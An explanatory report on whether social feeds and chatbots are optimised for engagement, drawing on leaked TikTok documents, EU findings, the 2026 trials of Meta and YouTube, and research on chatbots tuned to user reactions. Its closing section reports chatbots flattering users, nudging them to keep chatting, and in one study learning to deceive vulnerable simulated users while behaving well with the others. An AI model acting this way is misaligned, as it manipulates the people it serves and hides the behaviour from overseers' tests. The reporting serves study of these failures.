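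Together, the code and the experiments are good evidence that X's formula mainly rewarded engagement in 2023, and the August 2026 weights suggest that it still does. There is much less evidence about X's decisions than about Facebook's. Nothing comparable to Stepanov's memo has come out of X, so we don't know whether it has ever tested a feed that people liked better but used less, or what it did with the result.

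## TikTok: leaked documents, court filings and European findings

X has published its ranking weights but not how it decides which changes to keep. TikTok has published neither, yet outsiders know more about its goals because a leak and a botched court filing made internal documents public. The Chinese company ByteDance built the app around a feed called For You, which plays one short video after another and depends much less than Facebook's feed on who a user follows.

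### The 2021 document

In December 2021 The New York Times reported on "TikTok Algo 101", a guide in which engineers in Beijing explained the recommendation system to colleagues without technical training. The newspaper didn't publish the guide, but TikTok confirmed it was authentic, as Gizmodo noted. The engineers wrote that the company's "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users. According to Inverse, they optimised the feed for two closely related measures, retention and time spent, to reach that goal.

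This is direct evidence of an engagement goal in the broad sense, which includes return visits. The evidence for YouTube's target of a billion hours a day is comparable, but Cristos Goodrow described that target years later for a book, while TikTok's engineers were writing for colleagues and had less reason to polish their account.

The document also contains a simplified ranking formula, which Carrigan (2021), in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm*, reproduces from a newsletter by the news site Protocol:

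score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is the predicted probability of an action, E is the expected playing time, and V is the value the company gives to each. The formula is a weighted sum, like the one on the hypothetical platform.

The values aren't public, so the ones below are invented. Suppose TikTok is choosing between two videos for someone who has been feeling low, and the play term is the same for both.

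| Term | Value | Video about loneliness: prediction | Points | Recipe: prediction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Seconds of playing | 0.05 | 40 | 2.00 | 20 | 1.00 |
| **Score** | | | **2.20** | | **1.60** |

The viewer is five times as likely to like the recipe, but the video about loneliness ranks first because they will probably watch it for twice as long. Without the term for playing time, the recipe would score 0.60 and the loneliness video 0.20. Forty seconds of viewing adds the same amount to the score whether the person found the video comforting or just couldn't stop watching.

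According to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, the engineers knew that ranking by this sum alone could drive users away, because they expected people who saw only one type of video to get bored. They proposed showing more videos from a creator the user seemed to like and setting a daily limit on videos with the same tag. They also considered mixing in videos that the user might not ordinarily see.

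The engineers' stated reason for limiting repeated tags was that bored users leave, so the limit isn't good evidence that TikTok was willing to give up engagement for variety.

ByteDance seems to have used the same approach in China. Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* quotes Protocol's finding that a guide with an identical formula had been circulating on Chinese websites since January 2021. It appeared to describe Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. The TikTok guide also referred employees to a "Launch Process for Douyin Recommendation Strategy" that applied to both apps. That process would be better evidence of ByteDance's priorities than the formula, because it presumably shows how the company decides whether to keep a change.

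### The screen-time tool

In October 2024, after an investigation of more than two years, 14 US state attorneys general sued TikTok, alleging that it had designed its app to addict young people. Kentucky's lawyers had redacted the confidential passages improperly, so reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read them by copying and pasting the text. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes about 30 pages of this material, mostly the state's summaries of TikTok's internal studies and messages.

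TikTok tested a prompt that appeared by default after a teenager had spent 60 minutes on the app in a day. Average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4 per cent. Louisville Public Media (2024) reports that, according to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool by three measures of success and listed first improving public trust in TikTok through press coverage.

Less screen time was not one of the three, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. Kentucky also alleged that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10 per cent, or about 11 minutes a day. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention, which are also the goals in the 2021 document.

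If Kentucky's account is right, the 10 per cent threshold resembles the condition in Anna Stepanov's memo that Facebook wouldn't launch a change that caused a "material" drop in interactions. TikTok was prepared to lose some viewing time for a better reputation, so it wasn't trying only to maximise time. But it would have reconsidered a tool that worked well, which suggests that it cared more about use than about the tool's apparent purpose. This evidence concerns a prompt rather than the ranking system, though the company had the same overall targets for both.

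Other passages are harder to interpret. In an internal review of livestreams, a TikTok official wrote that the most engaging content "may not be the content we want on our platform", so staff knew that the two could conflict. Kentucky's investigators also said that TikTok changed its algorithm to show fewer people whom it considered unattractive. If so, staff were shaping the feed themselves instead of leaving it entirely to predictions of users' behaviour. But they may still have expected the change to increase use, and it would hardly show concern for users' reasons.

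The best-known figure from the filing, that an average user could become addicted in under 35 minutes, depends on how long each video lasts. TikTok had found that people form a habit after watching 260 videos, and the state assumed that each one lasts 8 seconds, the shortest length it mentions. At 30 to 60 seconds each, 260 videos would take between two and four and a half hours. TikTok's finding was also about habit, which is not the same as addiction.

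Alex Haurek, a TikTok spokesman, told NPR that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He also pointed to safety features TikTok had introduced voluntarily, including default screen-time limits. His objection has some merit, because the state selected the excerpts and a chat message isn't company policy. The project manager might have meant that the tool should help people notice how long they had spent and let them decide whether to stop, but that wouldn't explain why the first measure of success was media coverage. In his statement, Haurek didn't dispute the test results.

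### What donated viewing histories show

TikTok employees tested how quickly the feed narrows. One wrote that it took 20 minutes to fall into a "negative" filter bubble after following several accounts that posted sad videos. The Wall Street Journal ran about 100 automated accounts in 2021 and found that watch time was the most important signal for recommendations. TikTok replied that the accounts did not behave like real people, who have diverse interests.

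Donated data avoids this problem. European data protection law entitles people to download the records a platform holds on them. Researchers asked TikTok users to donate these records for *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023). They collected 9.2 million recommendations from 347 users, according to the University of Washington (2024), one of the institutions involved.

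Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used these histories to estimate how much of the feed follows from earlier behaviour. They took the first 1,000 videos of each of 220 users and proceeded in three steps:

1. They labelled a video "exploit" if it matched the user's past behaviour, for example by sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end. They labelled the rest "explore".
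2. They shuffled the videos between users and applied the same rule, to find out how many matches would occur by chance.
3. They repeated the exercise with five automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed at random.

The rule labelled slightly more than half of the videos in the real histories "exploit", compared with 31 per cent for the automated accounts and 20 per cent for the shuffled histories. Allowing for chance matches, Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that between 30 and 50 per cent of the videos followed from the user's earlier behaviour. TikTok may have shown the others to discover new interests or to keep people from leaving, but the histories don't show which. The second motive would fit the engineers' worry about boredom.

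The researchers then compared the users with the most and least personalised feeds:

| Average per user | Least personalised quarter | Most personalised quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos the user liked | 3% | 14% |
| Videos from accounts the user followed | 2% | 30% |
| Share of each video watched | 84% | 93% |

They conclude that likes and follows affect personalisation most, which seems to contradict The Wall Street Journal's result. However, the labelling rule relies on likes and follows. If someone likes many videos, later videos have more chances to match, so their feed will count as more personalised even if TikTok ignores likes. Watch time also varied little, since both groups watched most of each video. The comparison therefore can't show which signal TikTok's formula weights most.

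### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and places extra duties on the largest ones. These platforms must explain how their recommenders work and offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. They must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services each year, including risks to well-being and to minors. Article 34 requires them to consider how the design of their recommenders affects those risks, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.

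A finding that TikTok broke the Act doesn't by itself show what TikTok's software aims for, because the Act doesn't ban ranking by engagement. A company can break the Act by failing to examine or reduce a harmful effect, even if it doesn't aim for engagement. It could also openly maximise viewing time and still comply if its safeguards worked.

Platforms must also pay for independent annual audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The auditors mostly used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, to check that controls existed and worked at a given moment. Those methods suit accounting systems, but a recommender behaves differently for each user and changes as people use it. Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users.

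### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings. The second, in July, concerned strangers' access to minors' accounts, and the other two relate to the design of the feed.

The February findings were about addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The Commission found the screen-time tools ineffective because users could easily dismiss them, which is consistent with TikTok's own test of the 60-minute prompt. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite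 scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews.

In its November findings, the Commission examined the ranking more closely and objected to "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to someone's interest in sadness or body image with more and more videos on the same theme. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the alleged harm comes from repetition. Officials said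 they hadn't needed the exact algorithm and kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. The secrecy makes sense for enforcement, but it prevents outsiders from checking the result.

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which spaces out similar videos on themes that might be harmful if viewed repeatedly. The Commission found it ineffective. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok's 2025 risk report doesn't specify how much repetition the company tolerates. To show that its measures worked, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works.

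TikTok probably has better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, according to which the company introduced changes meant to prevent repeated exposure but withheld them from a control group of about 10 per cent of users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing this group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition and viewing time, which bears directly on whether TikTok gives up engagement to protect people.

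The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' explicit preferences, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). In the invented example, removing viewing time would put the recipe above the video about loneliness. Engagement would still be part of the formula, because likes and comments are engagement too. TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see.

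The case was still at the preliminary stage in mid-November, when *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) called for binding rules on platform design. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

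### The American service since January 2026

In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's US service, under a law that required ByteDance to sell it or face a ban. Oracle is among the main investors, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data.

Retraining changes the predictions in the 2021 formula, but not necessarily the values TikTok multiplies them by. The new owners could have kept ByteDance's values, or changed them without retraining anything. The 2021 guide and the documents in the Kentucky filing are therefore good evidence about TikTok under ByteDance, but they can't show what the American feed is optimized for now.

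ByteDance still uses a similar formula in China, where Douyin describes its ranking as the predicted probability of an action multiplied by the action's value, according to Pandaily. Nearly every large feed works this way, so the similarity is little evidence of ByteDance's priorities. ByteDance kept TikTok's European service. The Commission has demanded that the service stop relying on viewing time, which implies that viewing time still counts in its ranking, as it did in the 2021 formula.

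## The 2026 trials of Meta and YouTube over addictive design

The first American social media addiction case to reach a jury went to trial in Los Angeles in February 2026 against Meta, over Instagram, and Google, over YouTube. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, were also defendants but settled before the trial began. The plaintiff's lawyers drew on thousands of pages of internal documents and questioned executives about them under oath.

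### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff was a 20-year-old Californian whom the court identified only as Kaley or KGM. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She alleged that both companies had deliberately made their services addictive, causing her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Hers was a test case for thousands of similar lawsuits.

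On 25 March the jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. YouTube followed on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

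The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico sided with state prosecutors who argued that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. The jury set a penalty of $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal. That case was largely about child exploitation, so it is less relevant to what the feeds are optimized for.

### Goals for time spent on Instagram

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that he didn't give Instagram's teams goals for increasing the time people spend on the app. When he testified in Los Angeles on 18 February 2026, Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed him a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing time spent by 12 per cent in 2016 (Axios, *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations*, 2026). Zuckerberg replied that Meta used to set such goals but no longer did, having consciously moved away from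 them to focus on utility (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The 2015 email is strong evidence of an engagement goal because the chief executive himself gave a number and a deadline in it. However, neither the email nor YouTube's target of a billion hours a day shows what the company behind it was willing to sacrifice to meet its goal.

It is less clear when Meta dropped these goals. Zuckerberg said only that he had decided to drop them "at some point" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*). Most of the documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018. That would fit a decision around January 2018, when Zuckerberg announced the change to Facebook's feed that he expected to reduce time spent.

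Two documents from 2022 fit less well. One listed "milestones" in which the average time people spent on Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle report in *Takeaways* that Zuckerberg denied these were goals and described them as the growth Meta expected if it did its job well. The other was a performance review of Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, who wrote that his primary goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". In a document that *Takeaways* does not date, Mosseri also described a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent.

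Zuckerberg's distinction between a forecast and a goal is reasonable. A company might forecast viewing time to plan its advertising without rewarding anyone for increasing it. But Moehring and colleagues recommend looking for a company's priorities in how it judges its staff, and a performance review records that. If Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expected Meta to judge him partly by the time users spent on it, then that time was still a goal for him in 2022, even if his teams no longer had formal targets for it.

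Zuckerberg's explanation was that people use something more if it is valuable, and that time spent is one of the few ways to compare Instagram with its competitors. Even if value leads to use, time spent is a good measure of value only if people who use the app more also get more value from it. A teenager who wants to stop scrolling but can't will raise the average time spent as much as one who is enjoying the app.

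Zuckerberg accepted that some people use the app more than they want to, and said this isn't good for Meta in the long term. A company that believed this would give up some usage time now to keep its users for years, but it would still be pursuing engagement in the wide sense.

The remark closest to Klenk's premise came from a Meta insider, who described the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". Luciano-Adams doesn't say who wrote this, when, or about which app. It would be strong evidence if the writer was an engineer who set the ranking weights, but much weaker if it was a frustrated employee in another department. If the remark was about Facebook's feed, it was also an exaggeration, because the feed's ranking formula included terms for quality.

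### Children and teenagers

Meta's rules require users to be at least 13. Staff estimated in an internal document from 2015 that more than 4 million Instagram users were younger than that, including about 30 per cent of all Americans aged 10 to 12. Lanier showed another document with a goal of increasing the time ten-year-olds spent on Instagram, according to WYSU (2026). Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years earlier.

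Employees wrote in emails that Zuckerberg had made teenagers the company's top priority for 2017. A 2018 market analysis found that people who joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of those who joined at 20. It concluded that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Zuckerberg said that Lanier had misconstrued the document and that it might refer to services built specifically for children under 13. Meta's lawyers said the company had since abandoned such products.

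Zuckerberg also said that teenagers account for less than 1 per cent of revenue, because most have little money to spend and so aren't valuable to advertisers. This is a good answer to the charge that Meta wanted to profit from them immediately, but it doesn't address the argument in the 2018 analysis that people who join young stay longer. Zuckerberg presented Meta's interest in the long term as a reason not to get people hooked, but it also gives the company a reason to recruit children early.

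Except for the goal for ten-year-olds, these documents are about which users Meta wanted rather than how it ranked posts for them. Better ranking is an obvious way to increase the time ten-year-olds spend, but Meta could also have pursued that goal through notifications or new features.

### YouTube's defence of its target

Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube executive behind the billion-hour target, testified on 23 February. Lanier showed him company documents indicating that engagement was a priority in judging performance, and told jurors that Goodrow's pay had risen with the company's share price. Goodrow answered that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026). He also defended the billion-hour target as a measure of value to users (Dinzeo, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour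 watch time goal at Calif. trial*, 2026).

Goodrow's denial is more believable for today's YouTube, which uses satisfaction surveys, than for the years up to 2016, when the company followed his advice to pursue watch time alone. He seems to believe that long viewing is good for people. ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6* reports that he told the court his children spent five to six hours a day on the platforms and that it was "very good" for them. His sincerity matters for judging his character, but it doesn't change what a system built to maximise watch time does.

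Goodrow also said that YouTube regards a lot of scrolling as a failure, because it wants people to find something to watch as quickly as possible. But a system that maximised watch time would also try to shorten the search, since people looking for a video aren't watching one, so his point isn't evidence against an engagement goal. It also applies less well to YouTube's short vertical videos, where people scroll to get from one to the next.

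### Other causes and safety tools

Both companies denied causing Kaley's problems. Meta attributed them to her difficult childhood, and its lawyer Paul Schmidt told jurors that some researchers doubt that social media addiction exists. Zuckerberg cited a National Academy of Sciences report that found no evidence of a causal link between social media and mental health problems in young people. The psychiatrist Anna Lembke, testifying for Kaley, said the apps' features exploit weaknesses in developing brains. Google's lawyer, Luis Li, said Kaley had spent an average of 29 minutes a day on YouTube over five years, according to Fortune (2026). YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform.

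An average of half an hour a day over five years does not sound like an addiction, but it could include months of much heavier use. These arguments matter for deciding whether the companies owed Kaley money, but are less relevant to whether the software aims for maximum engagement. A system could have that aim and not harm a particular user, or could harm one while pursuing something else.

The companies' safety tools are more relevant, because a tool that works should reduce use. Goodrow pointed to YouTube's viewing timers and prompts to take breaks. Instagram introduced its Take a Break feature in 2021 and later added separate accounts for teenagers, with stronger privacy protections and restrictions on content. But documents showed that only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used Take a Break (Stanciuc, *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*, 2026). Mosseri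 said that fewer used it than he had hoped (Michigan Public, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*, 2026).

Take a Break is weak evidence that Meta was willing to give up engagement, because an optional tool that hardly anyone uses reduces engagement very little. The low usage doesn't prove bad faith either, since many teenagers may not have wanted to be interrupted. It would be more informative to know whether Meta ever tested a version that was on by default, and what it did if app use fell sharply. Kentucky's filing describes a similar test at TikTok.

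### The states' case against Meta

Mosseri gave this testimony in a different trial, which opened in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey represented them in court. They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, hidden the risks from the public and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*.

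Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had consistently put profits before safety. He said it focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that he also told the court that Meta earns nothing from people who stop using its apps. His description of Meta's priorities deserves weight because he worked there, but his remark about earnings repeats the business-model argument, which an outsider could also make.

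The trial ended on 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify. Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion over ten years to settle with 47 states, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta denied the allegations, and the jury never reached a verdict. The company had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that very unlikely, but even a small chance of such a loss gives a company reason to settle a case it expects to win.

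The settlement requires Meta to limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and to block their access between midnight and 6 am, and only a parent can lift these restrictions (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Young users will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised. These measures will probably reduce engagement, but Meta accepted them to end a lawsuit, so they are weak evidence of its earlier priorities. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and may talk to the state attorneys general. If that access includes the results of Meta's product tests, the auditor could learn which changes the company rejected and why.

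### What the verdict establishes

The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google were negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care, and that their negligence contributed substantially to one woman's injuries. The jurors did not have to decide whether a ranking system maximises engagement. A company can design a feed negligently even if its aim is harmless, for instance by never checking how the feed affects children.

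The punitive damages imply something worse than carelessness, because California allows them only with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety, so the award is closer to a finding about the companies' state of mind. But a company can knowingly ignore a risk to children without putting engagement above everything else.

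The jurors did not find Zuckerberg, the main witness, credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. That is a reason for some caution about his claim that Meta dropped its goals for time spent, though the jurors had no better way than anyone else to know what Instagram's teams were working towards in 2022.

The documents are better evidence about aims than the verdict is, but lawyers on each side chose which ones to show. Lanier picked the 12 per cent goal out of thousands of pages. Schmidt picked a 2018 email in which Zuckerberg told Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that he wanted technology to improve people's well-being. Many of the exhibits are eight to eleven years old, and their goals don't involve a trade-off, whereas Anna Stepanov's memo about Facebook does.

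### Liability for design and liability for speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers got around it by suing over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. This strategy also affected what the trial could reveal about ranking. Asking why Instagram put one post above another would have come close to the user content covered by the law, so the lawyers had a reason to focus on the features around the ranking system.

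Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, argues in *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that design can't be separated from content in this way. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so any harm must come from the posts. He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who says that a service's decisions about how to present posts are editorial. Masnick warns that if courts treat these decisions as product design, anyone who runs a small forum could be sued over how it sorts messages.

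The thought experiment shows that infinite scroll isn't enough to cause harm by itself, but it leaves open whether infinite scroll makes a difference when the videos are good. Similarly, a slot machine that never paid out wouldn't hook anyone, but the timing of payouts affects how long people play. Goldman's point is more persuasive for ranking than for autoplay, because choosing which posts people see first is much like a newspaper editor choosing which stories to put on the front page.

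Whether American law should protect that choice is a separate question from what the companies meant it to achieve. Masnick thinks the verdicts were wrong, but he also writes that Meta has spent years "prioritizing growth metrics over user safety".

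## Chatbots and companion apps trained on user reactions

A company that tunes a chatbot to users' reactions can affect the wording of what people read, as well as its selection and order.

The company records what users do after each reply, such as writing back, pressing a thumbs-up button or asking for another version. It then trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict that reaction from the conversation so far and a proposed reply. The company can have the chatbot draft several replies and send only the one with the highest score. Or it can use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot itself so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

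Using a reward model to choose among drafts works much like a ranking formula with a single term, so anyone who knows what the reward model predicts knows what the system selects for. Reinforcement learning instead changes the chatbot's parameters, and nobody can tell what the chatbot has learned to pursue just by reading them.

### Chai Research's engagement model

The clearest documented case is Chai Research's companion app, whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), by its developers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, describes engagement and entertainment as "the critical property to optimise for social chatbots". The developers started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

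Their reward model learned from a collection of 50 million partial conversations. In its simplest form, it treated a reply as engaging if the user sent at least one more message. For a draft reply r and the conversation so far h, it estimated

R(r) = P(the user keeps chatting | r, h)

The app drafted four replies each time and sent the one with the highest R.

This measure ignores why someone stops. Suppose a user writes that they should get some sleep, and the app drafts two replies. One wishes them good night and has a 20 per cent chance of getting an answer. The other mentions a secret and has a 60 per cent chance. The app sends the second, although the user has just given a good reason to leave. The system scores a reply by what the user does next, as YouTube's planning recommender does with its recommendations.

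Irvine and colleagues tested the method on live users, comparing each version with the same chatbot without a reward model. Average conversations grew by up to 70 per cent. In a 30-day test they also trained reward models on a different reaction, whether the user pressed the button for a new reply:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
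| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains, so a 30 per cent improvement would raise retention from, say, 10 to 13 per cent. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Even so, the version that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. A reply can keep someone typing because it annoyed or confused them, and a request for a new reply is a fairly direct sign that the last one was bad.

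Irvine and colleagues used the combined version in later experiments, accepting somewhat shorter conversations in exchange for more returning users. They describe retention as the measure companies often want to improve most. This fits Klenk's premise if engagement is defined broadly, and here the software's reward is close to the company's goal.

They also stopped short of literally maximising engagement, though for practical reasons rather than out of concern for users. Drafting 16 replies instead of 4 made conversations a further 13.6 per cent longer, but they kept 4 because 16 would have quadrupled the computing needed for each reply and risked slower responses.

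Chai also asked users to rate a small share of replies from one to four stars. Reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10 per cent. The researchers judged even these models by their effect on engagement, and they don't report whether users were happier.

### Later systems at Chai and Meta

GPT-J is primitive by today's standards, and Chai may have replaced every part of the 2023 system. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later Chai paper, still compares chatbots by retention and by the average time each visiting user spends. That is evidence of how Chai judged its chatbots in 2024, but not of how it trains them now.

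In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta explains in more detail how it improved the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes the models as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Between July 2024 and April 2025, it tested eight new versions on users for seven days each, and seven raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in what it calls breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

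The training relied on user reactions less directly than that description suggests, because most of the reward came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues found data on users' own behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward. They used predictions of whether someone would continue the chat within ten minutes, or give a thumbs-up, only to help select training examples. The project also aimed to keep the characters safe and get them to follow their creators' instructions, among other goals. The project is strong evidence that engagement was a main aim, but not that Meta would refuse any loss of engagement. A seven-day test also can't show whether people still liked the characters months later.

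A different Meta team trained a version of the company's general assistant partly on "love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a user will add a love reaction to a reply. Only about 1 in 1,000 replies gets one. The team chose love reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or so later.

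Han and colleagues combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, and varied only its weight:

| Version | Helpfulness | Safety | Love | Change in love reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

The aggressive version got the most hearts but lost more on the helpfulness score, and the team thought the moderate one balanced the two better. Too much weight on hearts also taught the chatbot to write things like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they finish a conversation. A reward for continued chatting would instead have favored keeping the conversation going. Hearts and continued chatting both count as engagement, so knowing that a company trains on engagement isn't enough to predict how its chatbot will behave.

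### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that it flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

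OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

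A thumbs-up is recorded behaviour, like a click, but it is also an explicit judgement of an answer, so the update didn't simply ignore what people say they want. People often like being told they are right, and a rating given seconds after an answer can't reflect what happens when they act on the advice.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for related reasons. The update did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

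*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees told the reporters that users of the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but the reporters write that performance metrics outweighed this concern.

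As in the Facebook case described in Anna Stepanov's memo, staff raised a concern about quality and the company kept the version with better numbers. But OpenAI wasn't knowingly choosing engagement over its users' interests if it believed that users returning daily and giving favourable ratings meant the product was better. It also reversed the decision within days, when complaints made that belief hard to hold.

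The reversal was only partial. OpenAI went back to a version from March to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described it as too sycophantic. The company promised to add tests for flattery to its launch process and to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to block a release, even when the model does well in user tests.

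HH was easy to catch because so many people noticed the flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) had already shown how a similar problem could stay hidden. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them for better ratings. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. An average rating from a small test group would therefore reveal very little about such a model. The researchers designed the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how often this happens with real ones.

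### What OpenAI measures

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

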